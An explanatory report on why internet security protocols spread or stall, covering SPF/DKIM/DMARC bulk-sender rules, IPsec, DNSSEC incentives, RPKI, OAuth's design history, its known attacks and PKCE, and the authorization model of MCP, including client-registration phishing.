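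All three were voluntary. In April 2015, Durumeric and colleagues found that 47% of popular domains with mail servers used SPF, but only 1.1% used DMARC and 0.2% asked receivers to reject forgeries. About 29% of the SPF lists covered tens of thousands of addresses or more. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) shows in a case study that such broad lists make forgery easier, because a criminal may be able to rent a server whose address is on the list.

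Owners had a good reason to avoid "reject". Mailing lists forward messages from their own servers and often alter them, for instance by adding a footer, so legitimate messages fail both checks. When Yahoo adopted "reject" for its own addresses in 2014, mailing lists malfunctioned and many people complained.

### The bulk-sender rules

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to authenticate their mail, which had been optional. From February 2024, anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and make the domain in the "From" address match the one verified by SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders of marketing mail also had to let people unsubscribe with one click. Yahoo imposed similar rules without specifying a daily volume. Google at first responded to failing mail with temporary errors, then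 began rejecting some of it in April 2024. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 for Outlook.com and its other consumer addresses, also with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day. It had planned to put failing messages in the junk folder but decided to reject them instead.

Google's rules also require senders to use TLS, although the STARTTLS specification had prohibited public mail servers from requiring it. Google can require this because it is as much a gatekeeper for mail as for the web.

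Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This is the company's own count, but no earlier measure had produced a comparable change in so short a time. The figure overstates the effect on forgery, because all three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", which lets a domain's owner meet the rules while still asking receivers to deliver messages that forge its name. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faulty SPF, DKIM or DMARC settings at 766 of 915 (84%) Chilean organisations that the state classes as vitally important, and a policy of "none" was among the most common problems.

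Small senders complained that rules aimed at marketers also affected them. Google requires SPF or DKIM even from people who send a few messages a day. It counts all mail from a domain and its subdomains toward its bulk-sender threshold, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A charity could therefore become one with a single appeal to its supporters. Newsletter writers who had used a free Gmail or Yahoo address with a mailing service had to buy a domain and learn to edit its DNS records. Volunteers who ran their own servers, without a large firm's staff to help, often had only a rejection code to work from.

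## DNS, routing and IPsec: security that depends on what others do

Google and Yahoo could make other mail operators adopt authentication by refusing mail that lacked it. No company has had that much power over how computers exchange packets, look up names or choose routes. The IETF published sound security specifications for all three, but anyone who adopts one gains little until others do too.

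### IPsec: a requirement on paper

IPsec encrypts and authenticates the packets that computers exchange. It works at a lower level than TLS, so in principle it could protect web pages, email and all other traffic at once. The IETF had a chance to put it into every device with IPv6, the successor to IPv4, which was running out of addresses. In April 2006, RFC 4294, a list of requirements for IPv6 devices, made IPsec support a MUST. Five years later its replacement, RFC 6434, reduced the MUST to a SHOULD (Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten's *IPv6 Node Requirements*, 2011).

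The mandate left out the hardest part of the problem, which was setting up keys. Two computers need a shared secret key before IPsec can protect anything, but RFC 4294 only recommended automatic key agreement. Without it, somebody has to enter the same key on both machines. That is feasible for two offices, but 100 devices that all communicate with each other form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and a browser has to reach servers it has never contacted before. Even with automatic key agreement, each machine needs some way to verify the other's identity. Websites had certificates for this, but most computers had nothing comparable.

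By 2003 Windows, Solaris and Cisco's equipment included IPsec, but people used it almost only for virtual private networks, the encrypted links between a company's offices or between the company and its travelling staff. A company that controls both ends of a link can install the keys itself, and it benefits even if nobody else uses IPsec.

Manufacturers also ignored the mandate and for years sold IPv6 devices that worked without IPsec. Meanwhile, application developers had adopted TLS and SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers), which they could build into their own programs. Jankiewicz and colleagues concluded that IPsec was "unlikely to displace the others" and that some devices, such as sensors, were too limited to run all of it.

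Defenders of the MUST wanted one mechanism on every device because people often misconfigured the many alternatives. In a 2010 debate on the working group's mailing list, one participant proposed keeping the MUST but exempting devices that could not comply. Bob Hinden replied, "That is the definition of SHOULD." He was right about the wording, and changing the MUST to a SHOULD probably did little harm, since the MUST had not led people to turn IPsec on. A July 2026 draft revision by Chown and colleagues keeps the SHOULD.

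### DNSSEC: why nobody wants to go first

When someone visits the library's website, their computer asks a resolver for the site's network address. A resolver is a server that looks up names for its users, and an internet provider usually runs it. The original DNS has no signatures, so an attacker who gets a forged answer into a resolver's memory can send all of its users to the wrong server. DNSSEC, which dates from 1997, lets the owner of a name sign its records. For a library with a name under .nl, the Dutch national domain, it works like this:

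1. The company that runs the library's name servers creates a key pair, signs the library's records and publishes the public key.
2. The registrar, the company that sold the library its name, sends a fingerprint of that key to the registry, which runs .nl.
3. The registry signs and publishes the fingerprint. The operators of the DNS root, the top of the directory, vouch for the registry's key in the same way.
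4. A resolver that checks signatures starts from the root's key, which it already has, and follows the fingerprints down to the library's key. It rejects any answer whose signature is wrong.

If the registrar skips the second step, resolvers can't verify the signatures and the work of signing is wasted.

Signing its DNS records protects the library from forged answers only when the recipient's resolver checks signatures. A resolver that checks signatures protects its users only when they look up signed names, because it still accepts unsigned answers for other names. Henneke (2019), who worked for SIDN, the foundation that runs .nl, calls this a "bootstrapping issue" in *DNSSEC for .nl*.

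Both sides also take a risk. If the library makes a mistake with its keys, its site becomes unreachable for people whose resolvers check signatures but still works for everyone else. The people who can't reach it are likely to blame their internet provider, which did nothing wrong.

DNSSEC deployment began in earnest after 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that forging DNS answers was much easier than operators had thought. Progress has been slow. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts checking at 36% of users and signing at 7% of domains in 2025. According to the industry site CircleID, the first figure mostly reflects which resolvers internet providers choose, and the second what domain operators do. If the two are independent, the chance that DNSSEC protects a random user's lookup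 of a random domain is about 2.5% (0.36 × 0.07).

### Paying registrars to sign

For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from the 20 most popular registrars and tried to sign them. Only three registrars supported DNSSEC on their own name servers, although this should be the easiest case because the registrar controls every step. At OVH, which offered DNSSEC free to customers who asked, 25.9% of domains used it, compared with 0.02% at GoDaddy, which charged $35 a year.

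Customers who ran their own name servers had to give their registrar the key's fingerprint, and 11 of the 20 registrars accepted it. One registrar took fingerprints by chat, and its support agent attached the researchers' fingerprint to someone else's domain. Two others accepted fingerprints by email without verifying the sender, so an attacker could have forged an email to replace a customer's fingerprint.

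At the end of 2016, only about 1% of .com, .net and .org domains published DNSSEC keys, compared with 51.6% of Dutch .nl domains and 46.7% of Swedish .se domains. The Dutch and Swedish registries had offered registrars a yearly discount for each correctly signed name and tested the names every day. The Swedish discount was 10 kronor (about $1.10). The Dutch discount was €0.28 according to Chung and colleagues, but €0.20 according to Henneke.

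Countries differ in many ways, so comparing domains sold by the same registrar gives better evidence. The Swedish company Loopia fully deployed DNSSEC for .se domains but not for .com. When Chung and colleagues bought a .com domain from Loopia, it signed the records but never sent the fingerprint to the registry. It did send one when they ran the domain on their own name server and asked it to. The Dutch company KPN behaved the same way outside .nl. Both companies could complete the process, but they did so by default only where they earned a discount.

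Factors other than money also influenced adoption. PCExtreme, another Dutch registrar, raised the share of its .com, .net and .org domains with DNSSEC from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days in 2015, though none of them earned a discount. Once a registrar has built a system to sign the domains that do earn one, extending it to the rest may take little effort. The Dutch government also helped SIDN by telling public bodies to adopt DNSSEC or explain why not, and a major maker of name server software helped by adding support for it. SIDN had forecast fewer than a million signed names in its first years of payments and got about 1.5 million.

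In *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, van Rijswijk-Deij (2018) compares large and small DNS operators, the companies that run domains' name servers:

| Domain | Discount for signing | Signed by large operators, July 2017 | Signed by small operators, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 63% | 8.5% |
| .se | Yes | 63% | 4.8% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| .net | No | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| .org | No | 1.1% | 1.1% |

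The size of the discount explains the gap. At €0.28 a name, an operator with 100,000 names saves €28,000 a year, which may cover the cost of building a signing system, while an operator with 100 names saves €28.

Operators did what the discount required and little more. Most signed their records with short 1,024-bit keys, which operators should replace every 90 days under American government guidelines. But about 92% of the signed .nl domains at large operators failed the guidelines on replacing keys, and most of these kept the same keys throughout the study. Replacing keys is complicated, a mistake can take a domain offline, and the registries did not make it a condition of the discount. Van Rijswijk-Deij recommended a newer type of key that is strong enough to keep for decades. SIDN now pays only for names signed with modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*.

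The payments did much less to get signatures checked. Henneke reports that Dutch internet providers were too big to care about SIDN's incentives, feared calls from customers who couldn't reach a site, and often outsourced the equipment. The two largest were each waiting for the other to start, even though more than half of .nl names had signatures by then.

### Automating the missing step

Registries can also reduce the work, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. In the newer procedure, the operator of a domain's name servers publishes the fingerprint in the domain's own records. The registry finds it, verifies that the existing key signed it, and updates its own entry, so nobody has to copy it into a form or an email. Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, do this.

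Registries for general domains such as .com need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. The .com domain alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world's total. The IETF has published common guidelines, RFC 10026, to help resolve the differences between registries that had been an obstacle. One recommendation is that resolvers store a new fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that an owner can quickly undo a mistake.

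Certificate authorities have meanwhile given domain owners another reason to get DNSSEC right. Since 3 March 2026 DigiCert, a large authority, has refused to issue a certificate if a domain's DNSSEC check fails, a change Realtime Register told its customers about in *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026*. If the owner has signed the domain, an attacker who forges DNS answers should therefore fail to get a false certificate from DigiCert, even if few internet providers check signatures. But DigiCert still issues certificates for unsigned domains, so an owner who is worried about outages can avoid failed checks by not signing.

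### RPKI: claiming addresses and rejecting false routes

Networks find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces the blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcements on. BGP does not check whether a network has the right to announce those addresses, so a typing error or an attack can divert traffic meant for another network.

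The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds this check in two parts. In *RScope (or RoVista+)*, Li, Xu and Chung give the example of a block of 65,536 addresses whose rightful network is number 4385. The block's holder publishes a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization, that permits network 4385 to announce the block. Other networks download the record and compare it with the announcements they receive. If another network announces the block, the networks that make this comparison can reject its route. They accept announcements for blocks without a record, just as resolvers accept unsigned names.

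RPKI spread slowly at first. In 2011 RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, opened a service that let address holders publish records without running their own certificate system. *RiPKI* (2014) reports that some operators said they were reluctant to publish records because a public record of who may announce a block can reveal a business relationship. In 2019 only about 12.6% of IPv4 address blocks had records, according to *SoK: An Introspective Analysis of RPKI Security* (2024).

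A few large organisations then helped RPKI spread. *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough* (2024) reports that the regional address registries began promoting it in 2018, the year Cloudflare announced full support for checking. Google, Amazon and other large networks began to check the following year. By 2024 more than half of announced blocks had records. The share was 67% in July 2026, according to a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. Coverage varies widely by region, and APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts it at 92% for IPv4 in South East Asia and 31% in East Asia.

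In *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that holders could, with minimal technical effort, cover 47% of the IPv4 blocks and 71% of the IPv6 blocks that RPKI does not yet cover. If just ten organisations acted, global coverage would rise by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6.

This concentration probably helps explain why RPKI overtook DNSSEC. Published RPKI records named 52,661 networks at the end of 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), while .com alone has about 3,000 times as many domains. Publishing a record also became worthwhile sooner, because once a few very large networks check records, a holder who publishes one gets some protection from all of them.

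As with DNSSEC, the two halves have not advanced together, but here checking lags. About 10% of providers enforced the check in 2020 and about 25% of networks in 2024, though the two estimates may not be directly comparable. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) names the fear of losing traffic because of faulty records as the main obstacle. Once an address block has one record, its holder has to list every network that may announce it, including a backup provider. If the holder leaves one out, routers that check will treat that network's genuine announcements as false, and a network that runs the check cuts its own customers off from those addresses because of the holder's mistake.

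A network that doesn't check route announcements can still benefit when a larger one does. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) traced test packets sent to address blocks that some network was invalidly announcing. Among 438 such IPv6 blocks, about 200 false routes were visible through the international carrier Angola Cables. The number fell to about 60 within a day, apparently because the carrier had tightened its checks, and later to between 4 and 20. Every network that relied on Angola Cables for these routes gained some protection without doing anything. Across all the tests, however, the share of packets that went towards the wrong network fell only from 17.9% to 14.0%.

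RPKI also verifies only the network at the end of a route, so an attacker can pass the check by inventing a path that ends with the rightful network's number. A newer kind of record lists which providers a network uses, but by July 2026 only 2.5% of networks had published one.

### The economics of waiting for others

DNSSEC and RPKI both have network effects, so each adopter benefits more as others adopt them. They also have externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than whoever decides whether to adopt them. When Angola Cables filters a false route, other companies' customers benefit, and when a bank leaves its domain name unsigned, a forger may rob the bank's customers.

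*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that systems are prone to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer when those systems fail. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anderson and Moore's view that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design" for making systems dependable. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) addresses the problem of the first adopters, who pay to deploy a protocol before enough others use it to make it worthwhile.

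A simplified example shows how this can stop a protocol that would benefit everyone. Suppose adopting it costs 10, and the benefit is 40 times the share of others who have already adopted it. When 20% have adopted, the benefit is 8 and a newcomer loses 2. At 30%, the benefit is 12 and a newcomer gains 2. The threshold is 25%, where the benefit equals the cost.

Below the threshold, nobody wants to join and existing adopters have reason to leave. Above it, each new adopter makes joining more attractive to the rest. Adoption therefore tends towards nobody or everybody. If everybody adopts, each gains 30, but people who decide one at a time, starting with no adopters, never reach full adoption.

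| Change | Net gain from adopting | Share of others needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40*s* − 10 | 25% |
| A subsidy cuts the cost to 4 | 40*s* − 4 | 10% |
| A lone adopter gets a benefit of 5 | 40*s* − 5 | 12.5% |
| The protocol comes bundled with a feature worth 12 | 40*s* + 2 | None |

A subsidy lowers the threshold, but someone still has to recruit the first 10% unless the subsidy covers the whole cost. The subsidy can be temporary, because once adoption passes 25%, people have reason to continue at the full price. Let's Encrypt's free certificates are a subsidy of this kind, except that they have no end date.

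A benefit to lone adopters works like a subsidy, but nobody has to fund it. If it is worth 10 or more, the first adopter loses nothing by joining. A company that used IPsec between its own offices was in this position. Bundling security with another feature that people already want gives even the first adopter a reason to join. Some website owners, for example, switched to HTTPS to get the faster HTTP/2.

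A mandate can move adoption past the threshold without changing the cost or the benefit. If a government forces 30% of people to adopt, the rest gain by following, and nobody has a reason to stop when the mandate ends. But the mandate must require people to use the protocol. Suppose that software accounts for 3 of the 10 units of cost, and setting up keys for the other 7. Requiring every product to contain the software only lowers the threshold from 25% (10 ÷ 40) to 17.5% (7 ÷ 40). The IPsec mandate required products to include the protocol, not people to use it, and many manufacturers did not comply.

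### Where the model misleads

The numbers are invented, and real ones vary between adopters. The discount for .nl names mattered mainly to large registrars, so SIDN could concentrate on a few companies. Adopters also differ in how much they protect others. One international carrier that starts to check routes protects many others, while ten small networks doing the same have little effect.

The example also has only one kind of adopter, whereas DNSSEC needs domain owners to sign and resolver operators to check the signatures. An owner's benefit from signing depends on how many resolvers check, not on how many other owners have signed. Checking is at 36%, well above the example's 25% threshold, yet only 7% of domains are signed. In the Netherlands, the payments raised signing above 50%, but the large internet providers still hesitated to check. Getting such a protocol adopted may therefore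 require persuading each side separately.

The benefit of adopting may also stop growing. Once most large carriers reject false routes, a small network behind them is already fairly safe and gains less from checking routes itself. Some networks may therefore never adopt RPKI's second half, even when almost everyone else has.

Finally, the example treats adoption as a yes or no. By that measure the large Dutch operators had adopted DNSSEC in 2017, even though most of their signed domains still used their original keys.

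## OAuth: a permissive framework narrowed over twelve years

OAuth is the IETF framework that lets a user authorize one program to act on another service without sharing a password. The IETF published the current version, OAuth 2.0, as RFC 6749 in October 2012. Unlike DNSSEC, OAuth was readily adopted, and it became the standard way to control access to online services. But a program could follow the specification and still be insecure, and the IETF did not formally advise against the riskiest options until January 2025. MCP builds its authorization on OAuth, so agent protocols have inherited both the framework and its later corrections.

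Before OAuth, a calendar app that needed a user's events from an email provider had to ask for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the consequences. The app had to store the password, usually in plain text, and could use it to reach everything in the account. The user could revoke the app's access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other app that had it.

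### How a calendar app gets access

Suppose Ana wants a calendar app to show the events she keeps with her email provider. In OAuth's terms, Ana is the resource owner and the app is the client. The provider runs an authorization server, where Ana logs in, and a resource server, which holds her events. The app's developer has already registered it with the provider, which gave it an identifier and recorded its return address, the web address where people go after logging in. The usual procedure is the authorization-code flow:

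1. The app sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the app's identifier, its return address and the access it wants, in this case to read her events.
2. Ana logs in and approves the request. The app never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with a temporary code attached.
4. The app sends the code directly to the authorization server, along with its own secret if it has one, and receives an access token.
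5. The app presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and returns the events.

The access token lets the app read Ana's events until the token expires. The token's scope, the set of actions it permits, does not include deleting events or reading her mail. OAuth defines no scopes, so each provider draws up its own list, which its resource server has to enforce. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Ana can withdraw the app's access without changing her password.

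The code passes through Ana's browser, where other software might see it, while the server sends the token straight to the app. This matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

### Why OAuth 2.0 left so much open

Web developers created OAuth 1.0 outside the IETF in 2007. When they brought it to the IETF, interoperability was already its weak point, according to IETF Journal's *Bringing OAuth to the IETF*. Version 1.0 also required apps to sign their requests cryptographically, which many developers found hard to implement. OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on TLS to protect tokens in transit.

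CIO's *OAuth 2.0 security used by Facebook, others called weak* reports an early argument about replacing signatures with bearer tokens. Eric Sachs of Google, a co-author of the draft, said that web developers "are not experts in security" and needed something simple. Eran Hammer, the specification's lead editor, replied that an app that sends a bearer token to the wrong server has lost it, even over HTTPS. TLS protects the token in transit, but not from an attacker who runs the receiving server. A stolen signature would have been far less useful to the attacker because it covered only one request.

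The working group also had to serve people with different needs. Hannes Tschofenig, a participant, explained in an August 2012 message that some cared most about websites sharing data, such as a photo site and a printing service, while others cared about smartphones, and that these two uses needed slightly different solutions. Large companies also wanted OAuth to fit their existing login systems. The group often settled such disagreements by leaving the choice to implementers or to a later document.

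RFC 6749 therefore offered four ways to get a token and did not define what a token looks like or how an app registers. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), by the project manager for the OAuth server at the Russian company Yandex, complains of "too much freedom". For example, the specification did not set the server's addresses or give apps a way to discover them, so developers had to look them up for each provider. RFC 6749 itself warned that it would probably lead to implementations that could not work together. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* quotes this warning.

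Hammer resigned in June 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and had his name removed from the specification. In a blog post on 26 July, excerpted by Financial Cryptography, he called the outcome "a case of death by a thousand cuts". *OAuth 2.0* (2012), a news report, quotes him as saying that version 2.0 was "more complex, less interoperable, less useful, more incomplete, and most importantly, less secure" than version 1.0. Slashdot's *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec* (2012) reports that he also predicted wide adoption and major security failures.

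Tschofenig (2012) wrote on the IETF's mailing list that Hammer had stepped down because the group rejected some of his design decisions, particularly one about security, and called this "nothing uncommon".

Defenders of OAuth 2.0 replied that its flexibility made it useful. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check* argued that a loose framework let people build things its designers had not planned, such as OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to log in. A working group participant had made a similar point to Hammer in *Re: AD Review of -22*, saying that developers could adopt one part of OAuth without adopting all of it. On the difficulty of implementing OAuth correctly, Tschofenig said in an exchange with Bray (2012) that web developers should ideally use a library and never read the specification.

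OAuth 2.0's success supports the defenders, but it doesn't show that the standard had to leave open every choice that it did. Twitter had adopted OAuth 1.0 despite its signatures. The argument about libraries also suited large companies best. Google could publish code that worked with its own servers, while a start-up with a dozen customers had to write its own or hope that someone else's would work.

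### Choices that proved unsafe

One of the four methods in RFC 6749, the implicit grant, skipped the code. The authorization server put the access token in the web address that returned Ana to the app. The designers meant this for apps that run entirely inside a browser, which at the time often could not send requests to another company's server. But web addresses end up in browser histories and can leak to other sites. An attacker can also take a token that Ana gave to one app and insert it into another. If the second app treats possession of a token as proof of identity, it logs the attacker in as Ana.

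Loose matching of return addresses made it easier for codes and tokens to leak. RFC 6749 let a provider register only part of an app's return address and accept any address that matched that part. If a provider checks only that the address starts with "calendar.example", it will also accept "calendar.example.attacker.net". An attacker can then put that address in a link to the provider's real login page and send the link to Ana. If she has approved the calendar app before, the provider may not ask for her approval again, and her browser sends the code or token to the attacker.

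Checking the domain name properly does not solve this if the app's site has an open redirector, a page that forwards visitors to any address in the link. The attacker names that page as the return address. With the implicit grant, the token is in the part of the address after a "#", and modern browsers keep this part when a page forwards them. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that this change in browsers altered the implicit grant's security model.

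The security researcher Egor Homakov used a bug in Chrome to attack Facebook's OAuth logins. He could obtain credentials for any app the victim had authorised. Dark Reading quotes him as saying he was discussing fixes with Facebook because "they are the biggest provider and their decisions matter".

Attackers could also intercept the code, especially on phones. A phone app often receives it through a private address scheme, such as "com.example.calendar" instead of "https". Many operating systems don't stop a second app from claiming the same scheme, so a malicious app may receive Ana's code. A secret built into the calendar app wouldn't prevent misuse of the code, because anyone who downloads the app can extract the secret. The malicious app can therefore exchange the code for a token.

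*1000 Ways To Die In Mobile OAuth* (2016) examined more than 600 popular mobile apps. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 (59.7%) implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. The researchers traced the mistakes to security-critical parts of the flow that were confusing or unspecified for mobile developers. This supports Hammer's complaint, although a clearer specification would not have prevented every mistake.

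### How PKCE protects the code

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which the IETF published in 2015 as RFC 7636, makes a stolen code useless to the thief:

1. Before opening the browser, the calendar app creates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it.
2. The app computes a hash of the verifier, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly reverse, and includes it in the first request.
3. The authorization server stores the hash with the code it issues.
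4. When the app exchanges the code, it also sends the verifier. The server hashes it and issues a token only if the result matches.

The malicious app has the code but not the verifier. Even if it intercepted the first request, it would get only the hash. The recommended verifier contains 256 random bits, too many to guess.

PKCE was designed for phone apps, but it also protects web apps that have a secret. Suppose an attacker steals Ana's code and inserts it into their own session with the real calendar website. Without PKCE, the website exchanges the code using its secret and shows the attacker Ana's events. With PKCE, the exchange fails because the website sends the verifier from the attacker's session, which doesn't match the hash sent in Ana's session.

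PKCE originally had a weaker "plain" method, in which the app sent the verifier instead of a hash of it, so anyone who could read the first request could defeat this protection. PKCE is also open to a downgrade attack, in which the attacker deletes the hash from the first request and the server treats the request as coming from an app that doesn't use PKCE. The server can detect this if it receives a verifier for a code that has no hash.

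PKCE does nothing about access tokens stolen after the exchange. It also doesn't stop a malicious app from copying the calendar app's identifier and starting its own request with its own verifier. Hardt and colleagues therefore want phone apps to use private address schemes only when safer kinds of return address are unavailable.

### What changed in January 2025

RFC 9700 (Lodderstedt et al.) is a Best Current Practice that updates RFC 6749. The table compares the two. A "public" app is one that can't store a secret securely, such as a phone app.

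| Practice | OAuth 2.0 in 2012 | RFC 9700 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Returning tokens in web addresses (implicit grant) | One of four standard methods | SHOULD NOT, unless the app prevents leaks and inserted tokens |
| Giving the app the user's password (password grant) | Allowed for trusted apps | MUST NOT |
| Matching return addresses | Partial matches allowed | MUST match exactly, except for port numbers when a native app receives the reply on the user's own device |
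| PKCE | Did not exist | Servers MUST support it; public apps MUST use it; RECOMMENDED for others |
| Return addresses without TLS | Discouraged | MUST NOT, except on the user's own device |
| Refresh tokens for public apps | Replacement after each use optional | MUST be tied to the app or replaced after each use |
| Stolen access tokens | Usually work for anyone | SHOULD be tied to the app that received them |
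| Apps that use several authorization servers | No specific defence | Defence against mix-up attacks REQUIRED |

The password grant let apps ask users for their passwords, which OAuth was meant to end. It had helped developers move old apps to OAuth. Lodderstedt and colleagues object that it trains people to type their passwords outside the provider's own page and does not work well with two-factor login.

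The rule on TLS reflects changes in the web since 2012. RFC 6749 did not require TLS at the app's return address because deploying it was then a significant hurdle for many developers. By 2025, they could get certificates for free.

The advice on stolen access tokens partly addresses Hammer's objection. An app can now prove with each request that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. This does much the same job as the signatures that OAuth 2.0 removed, but it is still recommended (a SHOULD) rather than required.

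A mix-up attack exploits an app that uses several authorization servers, one of them dishonest. The attacker confuses the app about which server issued a code, so the app sends an honest server's code to the dishonest one. The main defence is for the authorization server to identify itself in its reply so that the app can check which server issued the code. OAuth's designers assumed that an app would know its servers in advance, but an AI agent often does not. Parecki (2026) lists this identity check among the OAuth changes in MCP's July 2026 specification.

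Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that following RFC 9700 "may break interoperability" with existing systems, but recommend upgrading as soon as feasible. In December 2025, eleven months after RFC 9700 was published, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues) proposed additions to cover newly discovered threats.

### OAuth 2.1 and the state of deployment

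A developer who wants to use OAuth safely has a lot to read. *Mapping the Future of OAuth* (Bonfim, Santos and Braga) counted 33 published RFCs and 14 active drafts related to OAuth as of November 2025. OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine the most important ones into one specification. It makes PKCE part of the normal authorization-code flow and leaves out the implicit grant, the password grant and PKCE's plain method. In March 2026, John Bradley, who co-wrote RFC 9700, asked for the plain method to be removed, and several participants agreed (IETF, *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

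OAuth 2.1 is still a draft. The first version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), appeared in March of that year. In slides for a March 2025 IETF meeting, the editors planned to begin the working group's final review before the July 2025 meeting. The group now aims to submit the document to the IESG in December 2026, according to the status page for the draft by Hardt and colleagues. The latest version dates from October 2026.

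After OAuth 2.1 is published, a provider can keep customers with older apps connected for as long as it likes, because the draft allows one server to support both OAuth 2.0 and OAuth 2.1 apps. An OAuth 2.0 app that relies on the implicit grant or does not use PKCE won't work with a server that enforces the new rules for that app.

It is much less clear how many deployments follow the newer rules than how many websites use HTTPS. The figures from mobile apps predate RFC 9700 by years, so they can't measure compliance with it. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing systems are compatible with the new requirements and that attackers continue to exploit known weaknesses, but they don't say what proportion of systems comply.

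Outsiders can partly measure whether authorization servers follow RFC 9700. It requires servers to give apps a way to detect PKCE support, and recommends that they list this support in a standard published file. A researcher could collect these files and count the servers that list PKCE. However, a server that supports PKCE may still accept apps that don't use it. To find out, the researcher would usually have to register an app with each provider and send requests that the server ought to reject.

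## MCP: authorization added after release

MCP's first version, released in November 2024, included neither OAuth nor its corrections, though the designers could have drawn on both. The second version added authorization in March 2025, and each version since (June 2025, November 2025 and 28 July 2026) has changed it. Over the same period, the number of published servers grew into the tens of thousands.

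### The first two versions

An AI application connects to an MCP server through a component called the MCP client, in one of two main ways. With the stdio transport, the application starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly. With HTTP, the server runs elsewhere and the application connects to it over a network.

The first version of MCP suited local servers. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a migration guide for the AAIF, describes the original setting as a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connected to a server on the user's machine. Such a server already runs with the user's permissions, so a login would add little. But the first version had no authorization requirements for remote servers either, so operators could leave them open to anyone.

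The March 2025 version of MCP added a login procedure based on OAuth 2.1, which was and still is an IETF draft. Suppose Ana wants an AI assistant to manage her calendar events through her email provider's MCP server. The assistant is the OAuth client, the MCP server is the resource server, and Ana approves access on the provider's login page.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from this version on and notes that clients had to use PKCE. Bucknall and colleagues call it an optional feature. The descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the strict rules applied only to developers who chose to add authorization. Because that choice was optional, the new login procedure broke no existing server.

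The March version also deprecated MCP's original way of sending messages over HTTP, but that transport was still part of the specification sixteen months later.

### June 2025: tokens that work at one server

Suppose Ana's assistant connects to her calendar server and a restaurant-booking server, and both accept tokens from the same authorization server. If one token works at both, a dishonest operator of the booking server can present Ana's token to the calendar server and read her events. Eran Hammer raised this weakness of bearer tokens during the design of OAuth 2.0.

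The June 2025 version bound each token to a single MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which sets the current rules, requires the client to name the server it wants to use, both when it asks for Ana's approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The MCP server MUST reject any token not issued for it and MUST NOT pass tokens on to other services.

This protection depends on the authorization server supporting it. Clients have to send the MCP server's address even to an authorization server that doesn't, and a token from such a server might not specify where it is valid. The binding also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the server it was meant for.

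The June version also gave clients a way to discover a provider's addresses, which OAuth 2.0 had lacked. MCP users often paste in the address of a server unknown to the client's developer, so the developer can't look up its login page in advance. The June version therefore required MCP servers with authorization to publish a file that names their authorization server. When Ana's assistant sends its first request without a token, the calendar server refuses it and replies with the location of this file. The assistant reads the file and requests the login and token addresses from the authorization server.

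Developers who had followed the March version had to add the file and the new checks, but those who had built servers without authorization still didn't have to change anything.

### Registering a program that nobody knows

The developer of Ana's calendar app had registered it with her provider in advance. That is impractical when any client may connect to any server, so the March 2025 version recommended Dynamic Client Registration, an OAuth extension from 2015. The engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison (2025) quotes, said that "practically nobody actually implemented" it before MCP. It works like this:

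1. Ana pastes the calendar server's address into her assistant, which finds the authorization server.
2. The assistant sends its name and return address to a registration page that accepts requests from anyone.
3. The authorization server stores these details and sends back a new client ID.
4. The assistant opens the login page with this ID. Ana sees the assistant's name and approves, and the authorization server sends the code to the stored return address.

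The authorization server cannot verify the details in the second step. An attacker can register a client under the name "Claude Desktop" with the attacker's own return address, then send Ana a link to the provider's genuine login page. If she approves, the code goes to the attacker. Exact matching of return addresses does not prevent this, because the attacker's address is the registered one. Nor does PKCE, because the attacker began the exchange and holds the verifier.

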